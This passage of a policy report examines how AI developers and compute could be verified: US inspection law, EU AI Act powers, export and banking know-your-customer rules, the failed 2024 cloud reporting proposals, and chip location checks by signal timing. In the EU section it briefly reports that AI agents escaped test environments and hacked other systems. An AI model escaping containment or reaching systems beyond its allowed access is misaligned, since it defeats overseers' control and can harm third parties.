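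The law on permanent monitoring is less clear. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld a rule requiring electronic devices in trucks to record drivers' hours, largely because trucking is closely regulated. In 2019 a federal judge temporarily blocked a New York City law that would have made Airbnb and similar companies hand over data about their hosts every month. A device that continuously reported how an AI company used its chips would resemble both cases in some ways.

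It is also unclear what evidence inspectors would need to follow up a tip about a secret training run. Congress required a criminal warrant for this kind of inspection at chemical plants, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Constitution requires one. A treaty could not remove any such requirement, because the Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that international agreements cannot override constitutional rights. MIRI's proposal to open suspected sites within 24 hours would therefore depend on an American judge approving the search in time.

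Inspection from outside is easier to defend in court. After Dow Chemical refused to let inspectors back into one of its plants, the government photographed the plant from an aircraft, and in 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that it had not needed a warrant. Satellite pictures of a data centre would probably be lawful for the same reason.

Companies also have some protection after inspectors leave. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may owe compensation if it promises to keep them confidential and then discloses them. An AI company's secrets could be worth many billions of dollars, which gives the government a reason to let inspectors collect as little as possible, although compensation would not undo a leak to a rival.

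Whether companies accept an inspection may also depend on who carries it out. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared audits in nine fields, including aircraft safety and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. Government bodies tended to have more control over audits where the risks were serious and the information was sensitive. The comparison does not show whether this worked or whether companies liked it. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the AI tests that need the deepest access to a model, and leave much of the rest to private auditors under public supervision. Several proposed American laws would require outside audits, but none has yet led to a court case.

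### European powers over AI models

The European Union has gone further than the United States, with powers aimed more at models than at buildings. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. If the Commission cannot tell from these whether the developer is obeying the law, or if it is investigating an EU-wide risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through the developer's software interface or by other technical means, including source code.

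The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. It can restrict a model's sale and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. The articles on general-purpose models do not give its officials a right to enter offices or data centres, so an AI company in Europe faces less physical intrusion under them than a chemical plant does under the chemical weapons treaty. But access to source code could expose much more of what the company wants to keep secret.

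European courts have also been more willing than American ones to make companies wait until after a search to challenge it. In 2015 the EU's highest court accepted that European Commission competition officials could search the offices of the railway company Deutsche Bahn without a judge's prior approval, because the company could go to court afterwards. But it annulled the Commission's orders for two further searches, because the Commission had told its officials about a separate suspicion before the first search and they had come back with documents about it. The court would not allow this form of function creep, in which officials use a search for one purpose to start looking into another.

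The first large test of the Commission's AI powers may come soon. On 4 December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked them how they contained and tested their models.

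According to an October report in The Next Web, some lawyers argue that the Commission has no authority over such tests because the AI Act exempts research. The exemption covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but excludes testing "in real world conditions". An agent that breaks out of a closed test has reached the real world, but the companies could answer that they never meant to test it there, and the Act's definition of real-world testing seems to describe a deliberate trial. The exemption would help them less if the model was already on sale when the incident happened. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could examine a model that Europeans can buy, but not the earlier tests in which it escaped.

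## Know-your-customer duties in export control and banking

A government can avoid most disputes over warrants by making companies do the checking. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule requires a company to identify its customers, watch for warning signs and sometimes report to the government. The customer fills in a form and seldom learns whether anyone checked the answers or passed them on.

Most voters therefore never see the intrusion, or take it for a company's own paperwork. Sellers do see it, because they pay staff to do the checking, lose the orders they refuse and risk large fines for mistakes. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling to the Chinese company Huawei without permission. Axelrod (2023), the head of US export enforcement, told the Senate in *Statement of Matthew S. Axelrod* that this was more than double Seagate's profits from the sales.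 A KYC rule thus tends to have few opponents, though they are rich and well organised. But they have less reason to fight a rule that also binds their competitors, because they can recover some of the cost through higher prices.

The United States has had know-your-customer rules in export control and banking for decades. The banking rules have grown greatly, but two attempts to extend them failed, in 1999 and 2025.

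### What an exporter has to know

Many American export rules depend on what the seller knows. A product that normally needs no licence may need one if the seller knows that the buyer will use it to build a missile. The legal definition of knowledge, which the law firm MassPoint quotes, includes "awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness if a person wilfully avoids the facts.

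The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security licenses exports, and its *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* lists 29 "red flags" that should make an exporter suspicious. In one example, a small bakery orders several sophisticated lasers. In others, a customer offers cash for an expensive item that buyers usually finance, turns down routine installation, or gives a freight company as the final destination.

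The seller can generally take the customer's word unless there are red flags. If there are, the seller has a duty to inquire, and must then find an innocent explanation, drop the sale or put the facts to the bureau, usually by applying for a licence. A company cannot protect itself by telling its sales staff not to ask. The bureau calls this self-blinding and usually treats it as a reason for a harsher penalty. One employee's knowledge can also count as the company's.

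The first dozen red flags describe suspicious behavior by customers that any attentive salesperson could spot. Later ones require much more work. For one, chip factories need to estimate whether a chip has more than 50 billion transistors. For another, which the bureau added in September 2025, sellers need to investigate who owns their foreign customers. The bureau suspended that red flag for a year in November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China, so diplomats can evidently bargain over a KYC duty as they do over tariffs.

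In May 2025 the bureau published 11 more red flags for advanced chips, in *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. They include a customer that bought no such chips before October 2022, when the United States restricted their export to China, and a data centre that cannot confirm it has enough power and cooling to run them. The bureau also recommends that sellers look more closely at sites of 10 megawatts or more, and that they visit the data centre or send an independent auditor, which has a private company carrying out something close to an inspection.

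The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement* (2025), from the same day, extends the questions to the customer's customers. A seller may need a licence to supply a cloud company anywhere in the world if it knows that the company will train an AI model for a business headquartered in China and that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Still, exporters do not have to keep a standard file on every buyer. A 2024 proposal for cloud companies would have required more detail than the export rules do, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* (2024).

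### One suspicious order

Suppose a cloud company in Southeast Asia orders 1,000 AI servers, each with eight advanced chips, from an American company. Exporting these servers to the buyer's country normally requires no licence.

1. The seller looks up the buyer. It opened in March 2023, has almost no presence online and wants the machines delivered to a freight company. Each of these facts calls for a closer look.
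2. The seller asks where the machines will run, and the buyer names a data centre with 3 megawatts to spare. Each machine draws about 10 kilowatts, so 1,000 of them need 10 megawatts, even before cooling. The site could run 300 at most.
3. The seller now has to find out where the other 700 are going. It asks for the buyer's business licence, the location of its parent company's headquarters, a signed statement of how it will use the machines, and written confirmation from the data centre.
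4. The buyer may have a good answer, such as a lease on a second and much larger site. If the seller can confirm the lease, the order can go ahead.
5. If the buyer will not identify its parent company, the seller should refuse the order or apply for a licence and let officials decide.

If the seller ships the machines anyway and they turn up in China, prosecutors can use the arithmetic in the second step as evidence that the seller knew. But a careful smuggler would have rented a suitable building, paid for a decent website and ordered only 300 machines to avoid suspicion. A salesperson on commission also has a motive to accept a weak answer, and the seller may never see the machines again after delivery.

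### When officials go and look

The US government therefore conducts end-use checks, in which an American official visits a foreign buyer to see whether it is genuine, or whether it still has the goods and is using them as promised. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* counts 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, all but 54 of them after the goods had shipped. The total is about three times that of 2004.

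American checks on goods shipped to China depend on the Chinese government, because American officials have no authority inside Chinese factories. The checks began after President Bill Clinton visited Beijing in June 1998. In the last months of his administration, the Commerce Department announced the hundredth check and called it "a good sign" of cooperation. But by 2004 American officials were saying that China had frustrated their inspectors for years. That January GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, concluded in *Export Controls* (2004) that checks after shipment gave only limited assurance in any case.

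In April 2004 the two governments agreed on procedures for the visits and on a way to discuss disputes. The American fact sheet, *The U.S.-China JCCT* (2004), presented the agreement as a trade deal that would allow more high-technology exports to China. In October Kenneth Juster, who ran American export controls, said that the visits were meeting no resistance and had found no misuse. In his speech, excerpted in *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004), he offered more flexible licensing to any country that gave inspectors the access they needed.

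Access in China remained narrower than elsewhere. Chinese officials must approve each visit, which has to take place within 180 days of shipment, whereas American officials can visit buyers in other countries for up to five years. The law firm Kelley Drye describes these terms in *House 90-Day Review Report*, its summary of a 2023 House committee report. A buyer in China could use a machine as promised for six months and then move it, with little risk that American officials would check again.

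By October 2022, according to Axelrod, China had not allowed an on-site check for more than two years. The pandemic probably explains some of this, but the United States responded as if China was stalling. On 7 October, the day it restricted chip exports to China, it set deadlines for checks. If a government does not allow a check within 60 days, the bureau can put the company on its Unverified List, which makes buying American goods more cumbersome. After another 60 days the company can go on the Entity List, and may then need a licence for nearly everything.

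A company can be listed without having done anything wrong. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) that a company may be listed because of circumstances "outside of its own control". At the same time, the Bureau added 31 Chinese organisations to the list, including the chipmaker Yangtze Memory, and removed nine that it had managed to check. Listing companies for this reason is unfair to them, but it gives them a strong reason to press their own government to let the inspectors in.

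The change in Unverified List policy worked quickly in China. Two months later, Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing ‘Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022) quoted Alan Estevez, who ran the bureau, as saying "We are seeing better behavior". Officials completed more than 90 checks in China in the first seven months and over 130 in about a year. In the same period, the bureau moved every Russian company on the Unverified List to the Entity List, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024). The threat of losing American goods was much less effective in Russia because the country was already under heavy sanctions.

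The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) gives combined figures for post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong.

| Fiscal year | Checks | Exports per check |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 84 | 19,000 |
| 2021 | 84 | 25,000 |
| 2022 | 62 | 33,000 |
| 2023 | 238 | 8,000 |
| 2024 | 174 | 10,000 |

The checks in 2021 and 2022 were presumably in Hong Kong, since mainland China was allowing none. The last column makes the checks look rarer than they are, because most exports are ordinary goods that don't need inspecting. But the number of checks fell by more than a quarter in 2024. Of the 642 checks in the table, the auditors found that 99 were still open in the bureau's records months or years later, including 23 that had never taken place. In 13 cases the check had gone badly, but the bureau had not put the Chinese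 companies on its internal watch list. Managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. A month earlier, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General had reported that the bureau had no documented process for end-use checks.

China seems to have cooperated since 2022 because it was under pressure, without accepting that the United States has a right to inspect. Its cooperation will probably last as long as Chinese companies need American goods, so it is less likely to last in chips, where China is trying hard to replace them. The audit also shows that an inspection regime can weaken through the inspectors' own failures. The United States put considerable diplomatic effort into getting access, then did not fully use it.

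### The Bank Secrecy Act

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 made American banks keep records of their customers' transactions and report cash transactions above a threshold, which the Treasury set at $10,000. Banks and civil-liberties campaigners sued. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974) the Supreme Court upheld the rules by six votes to three, although two of the six warned that a significant extension of the reporting would raise difficult constitutional questions.

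Two years later, in *United States v. Miller*, the court made it much harder for customers to object, even though they have the most reason to sue because the records reveal their private affairs. Federal agents investigating an illegal whiskey distillery had obtained a suspect's records from his banks. The court held that he had no constitutional right to keep them private, because they were the banks' business records and he had given the information to the banks voluntarily. Congress restored some protection in 1978, with many exceptions.

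The system then grew. The $10,000 limit has never risen with inflation, and would be roughly $80,000 if it had. Since 1996 banks have also filed standardised reports on any activity they find suspicious, and they commit a crime if they tell the customer. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress made banks verify the identity of everyone who opens an account. eCFR's *Part 1010*, the government's online version of the regulations, shows that they were still in force in June 2026.

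In the 2023 fiscal year, banks and other financial businesses filed about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports and 20.8 million cash reports. Critics say most of these reports are useless. Regulators punish a bank for missing a criminal but not for reporting an innocent customer, so banks file whenever they are in doubt. In a 2018 study by the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, the typical bank heard back from law enforcement on about 4% of its suspicious-activity reports. That figure understates the reports' value, because investigators can search them without contacting the bank. The Internal Revenue Service's criminal investigators say they use the reports in most of their cases. But nobody has shown that 25 million reports a year help investigators catch many more criminals than 2.5 million would.

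### Two extensions that failed

In December 1998 four federal regulators proposed a rule called "Know Your Customer". It would have required banks to find out where each customer's money came from, determine which transactions were normal for that customer, and watch for unusual ones. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the four regulators, received more than 250,000 comments, nearly all of them hostile. Many came through a website run by the Libertarian Party. The regulators withdrew the proposal in March 1999.

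Since 2018 banks have had to understand the purpose of each customer's account, develop a risk profile and monitor transactions for suspicious activity. This rule covers much of what the public rejected in 1999, but it did not provoke comparable opposition.

The second failure was a register of who owns American companies. Criminals can hide money behind companies whose real owners are unknown, so Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021 to identify those owners. From 2024, most small companies had to give the Treasury their owners' names, birth dates and home addresses, along with copies of identity documents. The Treasury expected about 32 million companies to file. Owners who wilfully refused risked fines and up to two years in prison.

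Small-business groups sued, and judges blocked and revived the law several times. In March 2025, after a change of administration, the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the law against American citizens or companies, then issued an interim rule that exempted them. Only foreign companies registered to do business in the United States still had to file, so the rule exempted well over 99% of the companies the law was supposed to cover. In December 2025, a federal appeals court ruled that the law was constitutional. The Treasury's regulations still cited the law as a source of their authority in June 2026, so a later administration could try to restore the register without new legislation.

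### Visibility and function creep

One explanation for these different outcomes is that KYC duties last when ordinary people do not notice them. This fits the export rules, which most people never encounter, and suspicious-activity reports, which banks must keep secret. It fits identity checks less well, because everybody notices them when opening a bank account. But these checks, like airport screening, take a few minutes and apply to everyone.

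People would not have noticed the 1998 proposal much in daily life either, because banks would have done nearly all the work. They noticed it because regulators had to publish it and invite comments, and because campaigners explained what it meant. Timing may also have mattered, since the country was calm in 1999, whereas the identity checks followed the September 2001 attacks.

Since 2018, banks have had to ask most companies that open an account who owns them. The company register would have collected much the same information directly from the owners. Banks supported it, partly because they hoped it would save them work. When the Treasury exempted American companies from the register in March 2025, it left the banks' duty in place. Business owners apparently accept the question more readily from a bank that is about to give them an account than from a government that threatens them with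 prison. However, the Treasury's decision also reflected a new administration's dislike of regulation, so owners' resentment alone may not have been enough to bring about the exemption.

Function creep is a weaker explanation, because the Bank Secrecy Act has survived several expansions of its purpose. If using data for new purposes destroyed consent, the Act should have been the first of these measures to end. Congress passed it mainly to help catch tax evaders and other criminals, then extended it to drug money and terrorism. In November 2023 the government gave banks a special term to use when reporting suspected evasion of export controls, as the lawyer Abdelhady notes. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) recommended that banks "heavily weigh" a customer's presence on its lists, although a listing alone does not bar anyone from having an account. Each new purpose has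 given another agency a reason to defend the reports.

Most of these extensions were also public, unlike the NSA's interpretation of section 215. The register, by contrast, lost most of its coverage before officials had much chance to use its data for other purposes. Some owners feared such use, as many bank customers had in 1999, so fear of function creep may do more to block new powers than actual function creep does to end existing ones.

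The practice has caused some anger. In January 2024 Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, said that after the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, Treasury officials had given banks material suggesting that they search customers' payments for words such as "Trump" and "MAGA". Republicans held hearings, but Congress did not repeal the banks' duty to report.

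## How the proposals for cloud compute reporting were received

An AI developer can rent thousands of chips by the hour from a cloud company instead of buying them. In 2023 American cloud companies, unlike banks, did not have to check who their customers were, so a Chinese company that could no longer buy the best American chips could still rent them. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the United States make cloud companies identify their largest AI customers and report any that fitted a high-risk profile.

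A cloud company can identify these customers from its bills, without looking at their code or data. If a customer rents 10,000 chips for 30 days, the bill covers 7.2 million chip-hours, or about 10^25 operations if each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Egan and Heim suggested a threshold at about the amount of computing used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, which had cost an estimated $50 million to train. Only a handful of customers would have reached it. The cloud company would get a warning when a customer passed 50% and then 80% of the threshold, and would have to cut off anyone who crossed it without passing the identity checks.

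Renting also gives a government more control than selling does, because a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, while an exported chip can't be recalled. Egan and Heim therefore opposed a complete ban on renting chips to Chinese companies, which they thought would cost American companies business and push China to build its own. They also warned that rules that seriously affected privacy would probably provoke a backlash from industry, citing Apple's 2016 dispute with the FBI.

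*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed a larger role for cloud companies, similar to that of airlines, which already check passengers' identities and refuse to let some of them board. Cloud companies could protect AI models from theft, keep records of who used how much computing, check what developers told the government, and cut off those who broke the rules. A developer that reported a small training run could then expect officials to compare its report with the cloud company's records.

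The records would show the size of a job better than its purpose. In one set of experiments, a program that looked only at technical data such as chip activity identified the type of AI model with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues point out that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake means reporting an innocent customer to the government. Suppose a cloud company runs 10,000 large jobs a year, of which 20 are reportable. A program that was right 95% of the time about each kind of job would catch 19 of the 20, but it would also wrongly flag about 500 others. A customer could also split a training run among several cloud companies, which the companies would notice only by comparing records. Some cloud companies have little reason to report honestly, because they own the AI developer they would be reporting on or have invested billions in it.

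### The two proposals of 2024

On 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write customer-identification rules for cloud companies. The order was aimed at foreign hackers, who often rent American servers. It covered foreign customers of infrastructure as a service (Hayes, Tremaine and colleagues, 2021, *US Infrastructure as a Service Providers (IaaS)*). President Biden's order on AI in October 2023 added a duty to report foreign customers who trained large models.

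The department proposed to carry out both orders with a single rule, which it announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024). Egan and Heim had suggested using the 2021 order in this way, with light checks on everyone and thorough checks on the largest users. But combining the orders meant that a duty concerning a few AI developers now depended on a much more controversial one concerning every foreigner who rented a server.

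The text of this cloud proposal, which appears in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), would have worked as follows.

1. Before opening an account, the cloud company finds out whether the customer is American, and whether everyone who controls the customer or owns at least 25% of it is too. If so, the rule does not apply to that account.
2. A foreign customer gives its name, address, payment details, email address and telephone number. The company verifies the customer's identity, also records the internet addresses the customer connects from, and keeps all this for at least two years after the account closes or was last used.
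3. If the company knows that a foreign customer's order could result in the training of a large AI model that might help with cyberattacks, it tells the department within 15 days. Its report includes the customer's details, the estimated number of operations, the expected dates and how the customer will protect the finished model from theft.
4. The department can ask for more, and the company has another 15 days to answer.

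"Knowledge" meant the same as in the export rules, so a company could not escape its obligations by avoiding the facts. American companies would also have had to make their foreign resellers do the same checks. A company with a good programme against abuse could apply for an exemption from the identity checks, but not from the training reports.

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a separate rule requiring American developers to report on themselves. According to the Federal Register (2024), anyone planning a large enough training run or computing cluster in the next six months would have to notify the bureau, which would reply with questions. The developer would have 30 days to describe its security, say who owned the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and give the results of safety tests. After a notification, it would have to confirm every quarter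 that it had nothing new to report, until it had done so seven times in a row.

| | Cloud proposal, January 2024 | Developer proposal, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | American cloud companies, also on behalf of their foreign resellers | American companies, and anyone else in the United States, above a threshold |
| About whom | Their foreign customers | Themselves |
| How often | Within 15 days of a reportable order | Every quarter |
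| Threshold | None for identity checks. The department would set one for training reports later | 10^26 operations for a training run. For a cluster, 10^20 operations a second and very fast connections between machines |
| Penalty | Up to $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the deal if that is more. For wilful violations, up to $1 million or 20 years in prison, or both | None in the proposal. The law behind it allows up to $10,000 or a year in prison, or both, for wilful refusal |
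| Companies affected | Disputed, from 25 to more than 17,000 | Between zero and 15 |

A cluster at the developer proposal's threshold would have about 100,000 H100 chips and could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about a month. A developer with 29,000 chips could complete the same run in 100 days, and would have to report the run but not the cluster.

The bureau expected the developers to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on their answers. If 15 companies shared the work equally, each would spend about 333 hours, or roughly two months of one employee's time. The bureau had also tried out the questions in a compulsory survey, which it sent in January 2024 to companies it believed were developing such models. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government question companies about what they can supply for national defence. The bureau reported that it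 had collected the information Biden's order required.

### Cost, privacy and foreign customers

The department received 522 comments on the cloud proposal by the 29 April 2024 deadline, according to Akin's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). Some urged it to drop the disclosure requirements, and others urged it to apply them to fewer products and companies.

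Small web hosts feared the cost of complying. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents companies that run websites, data centres and internet addresses, said the department had defined cloud services so loosely that a blogging platform might count. The department's low estimate was 25 affected companies, but the coalition considered a census category with over 17,000 companies a much better match.

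The two sides were just as far apart on the cost of each check. The department expected a check to take 20 minutes and cost $39, while the coalition cited a survey in which banks spent between $500 and $4,500 on each customer review. For a host with 5,000 foreign customers, the total would be $195,000 at the department's rate and at least $2.5 million at the banks'. The banks' figures are probably too high for web hosts, because a global bank has to learn far more about a corporate client than a host would about someone renting a server. But the coalition was right that a host with no compliance staff would have to hire some, and Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, made the same point.

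The identity checks would also have applied to Americans, because a host cannot tell which customers are foreign until it has checked everyone. The coalition warned against requiring people "to get a license to use the Internet". The Consumer Choice Center (2024) worried that hackers would steal the addresses and card numbers that cloud companies would have to store. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a civil liberties group, supported the proposal's aim but objected to companies reporting subscribers' information to the government. Most identity records would have stayed with the cloud company until officials asked for them, but each training report would have included the customer's payment details and internet addresses.

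Some of the proposed reporting might have been illegal. The US-China Business Council's *USCBC Comments on Bureau of Industry and Security* argued that the US Stored Communications Act bars cloud companies from handing over customer records without legal process. Voci raised European privacy law, fearing that a new American demand for Europeans' data would endanger the recent agreement between the EU and the United States on transferring personal data. That agreement replaced one that the EU's highest court had struck down in 2020 because of American surveillance.

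Both business groups expected foreign customers to leave. The US-China Business Council, whose members include American cloud companies, said Huawei and Alibaba would probably gain customers, especially in poorer countries where buyers worry less about Chinese data collection. NetChoice (2024), a trade association for internet companies, thought the training reports would hold back AI development and help foreign competitors. This is a standard argument against almost any regulation of exporters, and none of these groups could say how many customers would leave. But it was more plausible for cloud companies than for banks, because banks face similar identity rules in most countries, while foreign cloud companies, as Voci noted, generally did not check identities.

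### Whether the checks would work

Critics also doubted the checks would stop hackers. In September 2023, a committee of telecommunications executives that advises the president had concluded that identity checks were unlikely to reduce foreign hackers' abuse of American servers. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition and Voci both cited the committee's report. Voci explained that skilled attackers steal real customers' passwords, pay with prepaid cards and abandon a server as soon as anyone notices them. In 2023, attackers who had broken into one computer took an average of 62 minutes to move to others on the same network.

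These were good arguments against the part of the rule aimed at hackers, but they apply much less well to AI training. A hacker may need one cheap server for an hour, while training a model with 10^26 operations takes tens of thousands of chips for months. Egan and Heim point out that customers on that scale usually negotiate with a sales team. A Chinese company could still hide behind a company registered elsewhere, but it would have to keep up the disguise while spending tens of millions of dollars or more.

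The department made the training reports harder to defend by leaving out the threshold. It described the covered models by what they might do, such as help someone find software flaws or spread disinformation, and promised to publish technical conditions later. The coalition objected that almost any model could help a criminal with something, so cautious companies would report every foreign AI customer. It added that cloud companies could not monitor their customers' work. The US-China Business Council agreed that cloud companies generally could not see this work, and said that customers would never store sensitive data with a company that could.

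Heim and colleagues had interviewed six cloud companies and found that they often collected technical data about customers' jobs to improve their services. This is mostly compatible with the trade groups' position, because a cloud company can estimate how much computing a job uses, and perhaps tell that it is a training run, but cannot tell whether the finished model will be good at hacking. A rule that simply required a report above 10^26 operations would have depended only on what companies could measure. The coalition asked for a weaker rule that would let companies rely on whatever customers certified about their own models.

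The coalition's legal objections were more fundamental. The cloud proposal relied on a law that lets the president control dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency. The coalition doubted that this law covered business entirely between Americans, or the transmission of information. It also argued that the department could not set the missing threshold simply by publishing it, because a standard that decides who has to report is a binding rule that the public has a right to comment on first. No court ruled on these arguments.

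### Divisions among the companies

The largest cloud companies disagreed. In 2023, before the government had proposed any KYC checks, Microsoft called for them on users of the most powerful AI computing, and in its comments it argued for targeted checks. Friedman reports in *BSA's Commerce Comments Address Reducing Costs for IaaS Providers* that Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud company, raised security concerns about the requirements. NetChoice, whose members include Amazon and Google, warned in its comments that the government depended too much on Microsoft. A large company can afford a compliance department more easily than its smaller rivals, so its support for a rule is not good evidence that the industry would accept it.

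Some outside experts were more sympathetic. Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), analysts at Georgetown University, seem to have given the proposal qualified support in comments that begin "Despite its limitations". Heim and colleagues supported training reports but distinguished their own scheme from the identity checks on all foreign customers. They noted that critics considered those checks ineffective and bad for privacy, and said that a rule limited to the most advanced AI would avoid much of the burden.

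In comments on an earlier round of the plan, the Motion Picture Association, which represents Hollywood studios, argued for a broader definition that would bring companies that register website names, place online advertisements and process payments under the rule. The studios have spent years trying to identify the people behind pirate websites, and identity checks meant for foreign hackers would have helped them. Function creep usually begins after a power exists, but the association asked for this expansion before the department had written the rule.

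### What happened to the proposals

President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office. The developer proposal was meant to carry out that order. Comments on it had closed on 11 October 2024, and AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still listed it as unfinished in November. The Republican Party had promised to repeal Biden's order in July 2024, two months before the bureau published the proposal. The change of government is enough to explain why the developer proposal failed, although complaints from companies may have helped shape the party's promise.

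The fate of the cloud proposal is harder to explain because half of it rested on Trump's own 2021 order, which he did not revoke when he revoked Biden's. The proposal had also stalled before he returned to office. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, expected final rules by the end of 2024, and Akin's lawyers also thought the bureau would issue them. Biden's officials had almost nine months after the comments closed but did not issue the rules, though in that time the bureau wrote both the developer proposal and the export rule that sorted countries into three groups.

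Industry pressure could explain the delay. The bureau may also have been short of staff, doubted its legal authority or decided that chip exports mattered more. Under Trump, a general dislike of regulation could have been enough to stall the proposal. The public record does not show how much each factor mattered, and the fact that the comments came before the delay does not prove that they caused it.

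There is even less evidence that the public resisted. In 1999 a single banking regulator received nearly 500 times as many comments on its KYC proposal as the cloud proposal received. Most voters probably never heard of the cloud proposal. Its failure is therefore weak evidence that people come to resent intrusive checks, and somewhat better evidence that a KYC rule has few but well-organised opponents.

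As of December 2026, there is no public sign that the department has finalised either proposal. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the cloud proposal as unfinished in March 2025. Trump's revocation did not change the laws the department used to write the two proposals. A later president could give the department the same instructions, as long as Congress keeps renewing the Defense Production Act.

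Neither proposal took effect, so neither can show how long companies would put up with reporting. The closest evidence is the January 2024 survey, which covered a few rich companies' own work and came with a promise of confidentiality. The companies seem to have answered without a public fight, but only once, and under an administration that several of them had already promised to cooperate with on safety. The survey is therefore weak evidence of whether companies would keep filing reports every three months for decades.

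### Chinese companies' remote use of chips

Some of the same checks have returned as conditions on exports. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has applied many of the know-your-customer requirements in Biden's three-group export rule to particular deals and countries, although it refuses to enforce the rule itself. A foreign data centre that wants American chips may therefore have to screen its customers. The chips give it a reason to agree, whereas the cloud proposal offered companies only relief from penalties.

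The other aim of the cloud proposal was to find out which foreigners were training large models on American chips. Congress has turned this into an attempt to stop Chinese companies from doing so. Export controls cover the shipment of a chip, but renting time on a chip in Malaysia does not usually count as an export, so an ordinary Chinese technology company can still do it. The exception is training for Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, which the bureau warned suppliers about in May 2025. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* notes that the warning also covers Americans who provide services for such training.

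The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote use as well as for shipment. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. Its supporters have since attached the limit to the AI Overwatch Act, a bill that would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can with arms sales. (A separate bill, the Chip Security Act, deals with where the chips physically are.)

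That majority suggests a check is much easier to enact when politicians present it as a restriction on China than as a duty on American business. The register of company owners similarly survived only for foreign companies. But the members were voting on a power to restrict Chinese companies, and did not have to decide how cloud companies would identify those companies.

A cloud company that needed a licence to serve Chinese customers would have to identify them, including those that rent through a reseller or a subsidiary in Singapore. It would have to ask customers who owns them, keep the answers and watch for customers concealing their ownership, which is most of what the department proposed in January 2024. The licence requirement could also apply more widely abroad than the cloud proposal, because American export law can cover American chips in data centres owned by foreign companies.

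If the department applied the limit only to advanced AI chips, only the relatively few companies that rent them out would have to do the checks, and small web hosts would be exempt. That would resolve the complaint about cost but not the one about foreign customers, since a German company might still prefer a cloud provider that did not have to report to the US government, or one that used Chinese chips. The government would also learn nothing from the checks about dangerous training by American companies, which the developer proposal would have covered.

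## The dispute over location tracking in AI chips

Limits on who may buy or rent a chip work only if the chip stays where the seller sent it. *The Chip Security Act*, in which the AI safety lobby group CAIS Action Fund defends a bill that would make exporters check where their chips are, cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 AI chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, to China in 2024. The estimate comes from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, which gave a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. American officials check only a small share of exports in person, so the bill's supporters want the chips to help show where they are.

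### How timing limits a chip's location

1. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. The signature shows which chip answered, and the random number shows that the answer is fresh.
3. The server stops the clock and works out how far away the chip could be.

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond. If a signal's round trip takes 10 milliseconds, it travels for at most five each way, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the signal's source. Internet traffic mostly runs through glass fibre at about two-thirds of that speed, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 km. Someone cheating might have a faster radio link, so 1,500 km is the safer figure.

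Someone hiding a smuggled chip can delay its reply to the server but can't make the signal travel faster than light. The chip can therefore appear farther from the server than it is, but not nearer, unless someone extracts its key and puts it in a computer close to the server.

If a chip answers a server in Singapore in 10 milliseconds, it cannot be on the island of Hainan, in China's far south, or in any city on the Chinese mainland. Even Hainan is almost 2,000 km away, too far for a reply in that time. It is harder to show that a chip in Hanoi is outside China, because the border is less than 150 km away. The chip would have to answer a server in Hanoi in under a millisecond.

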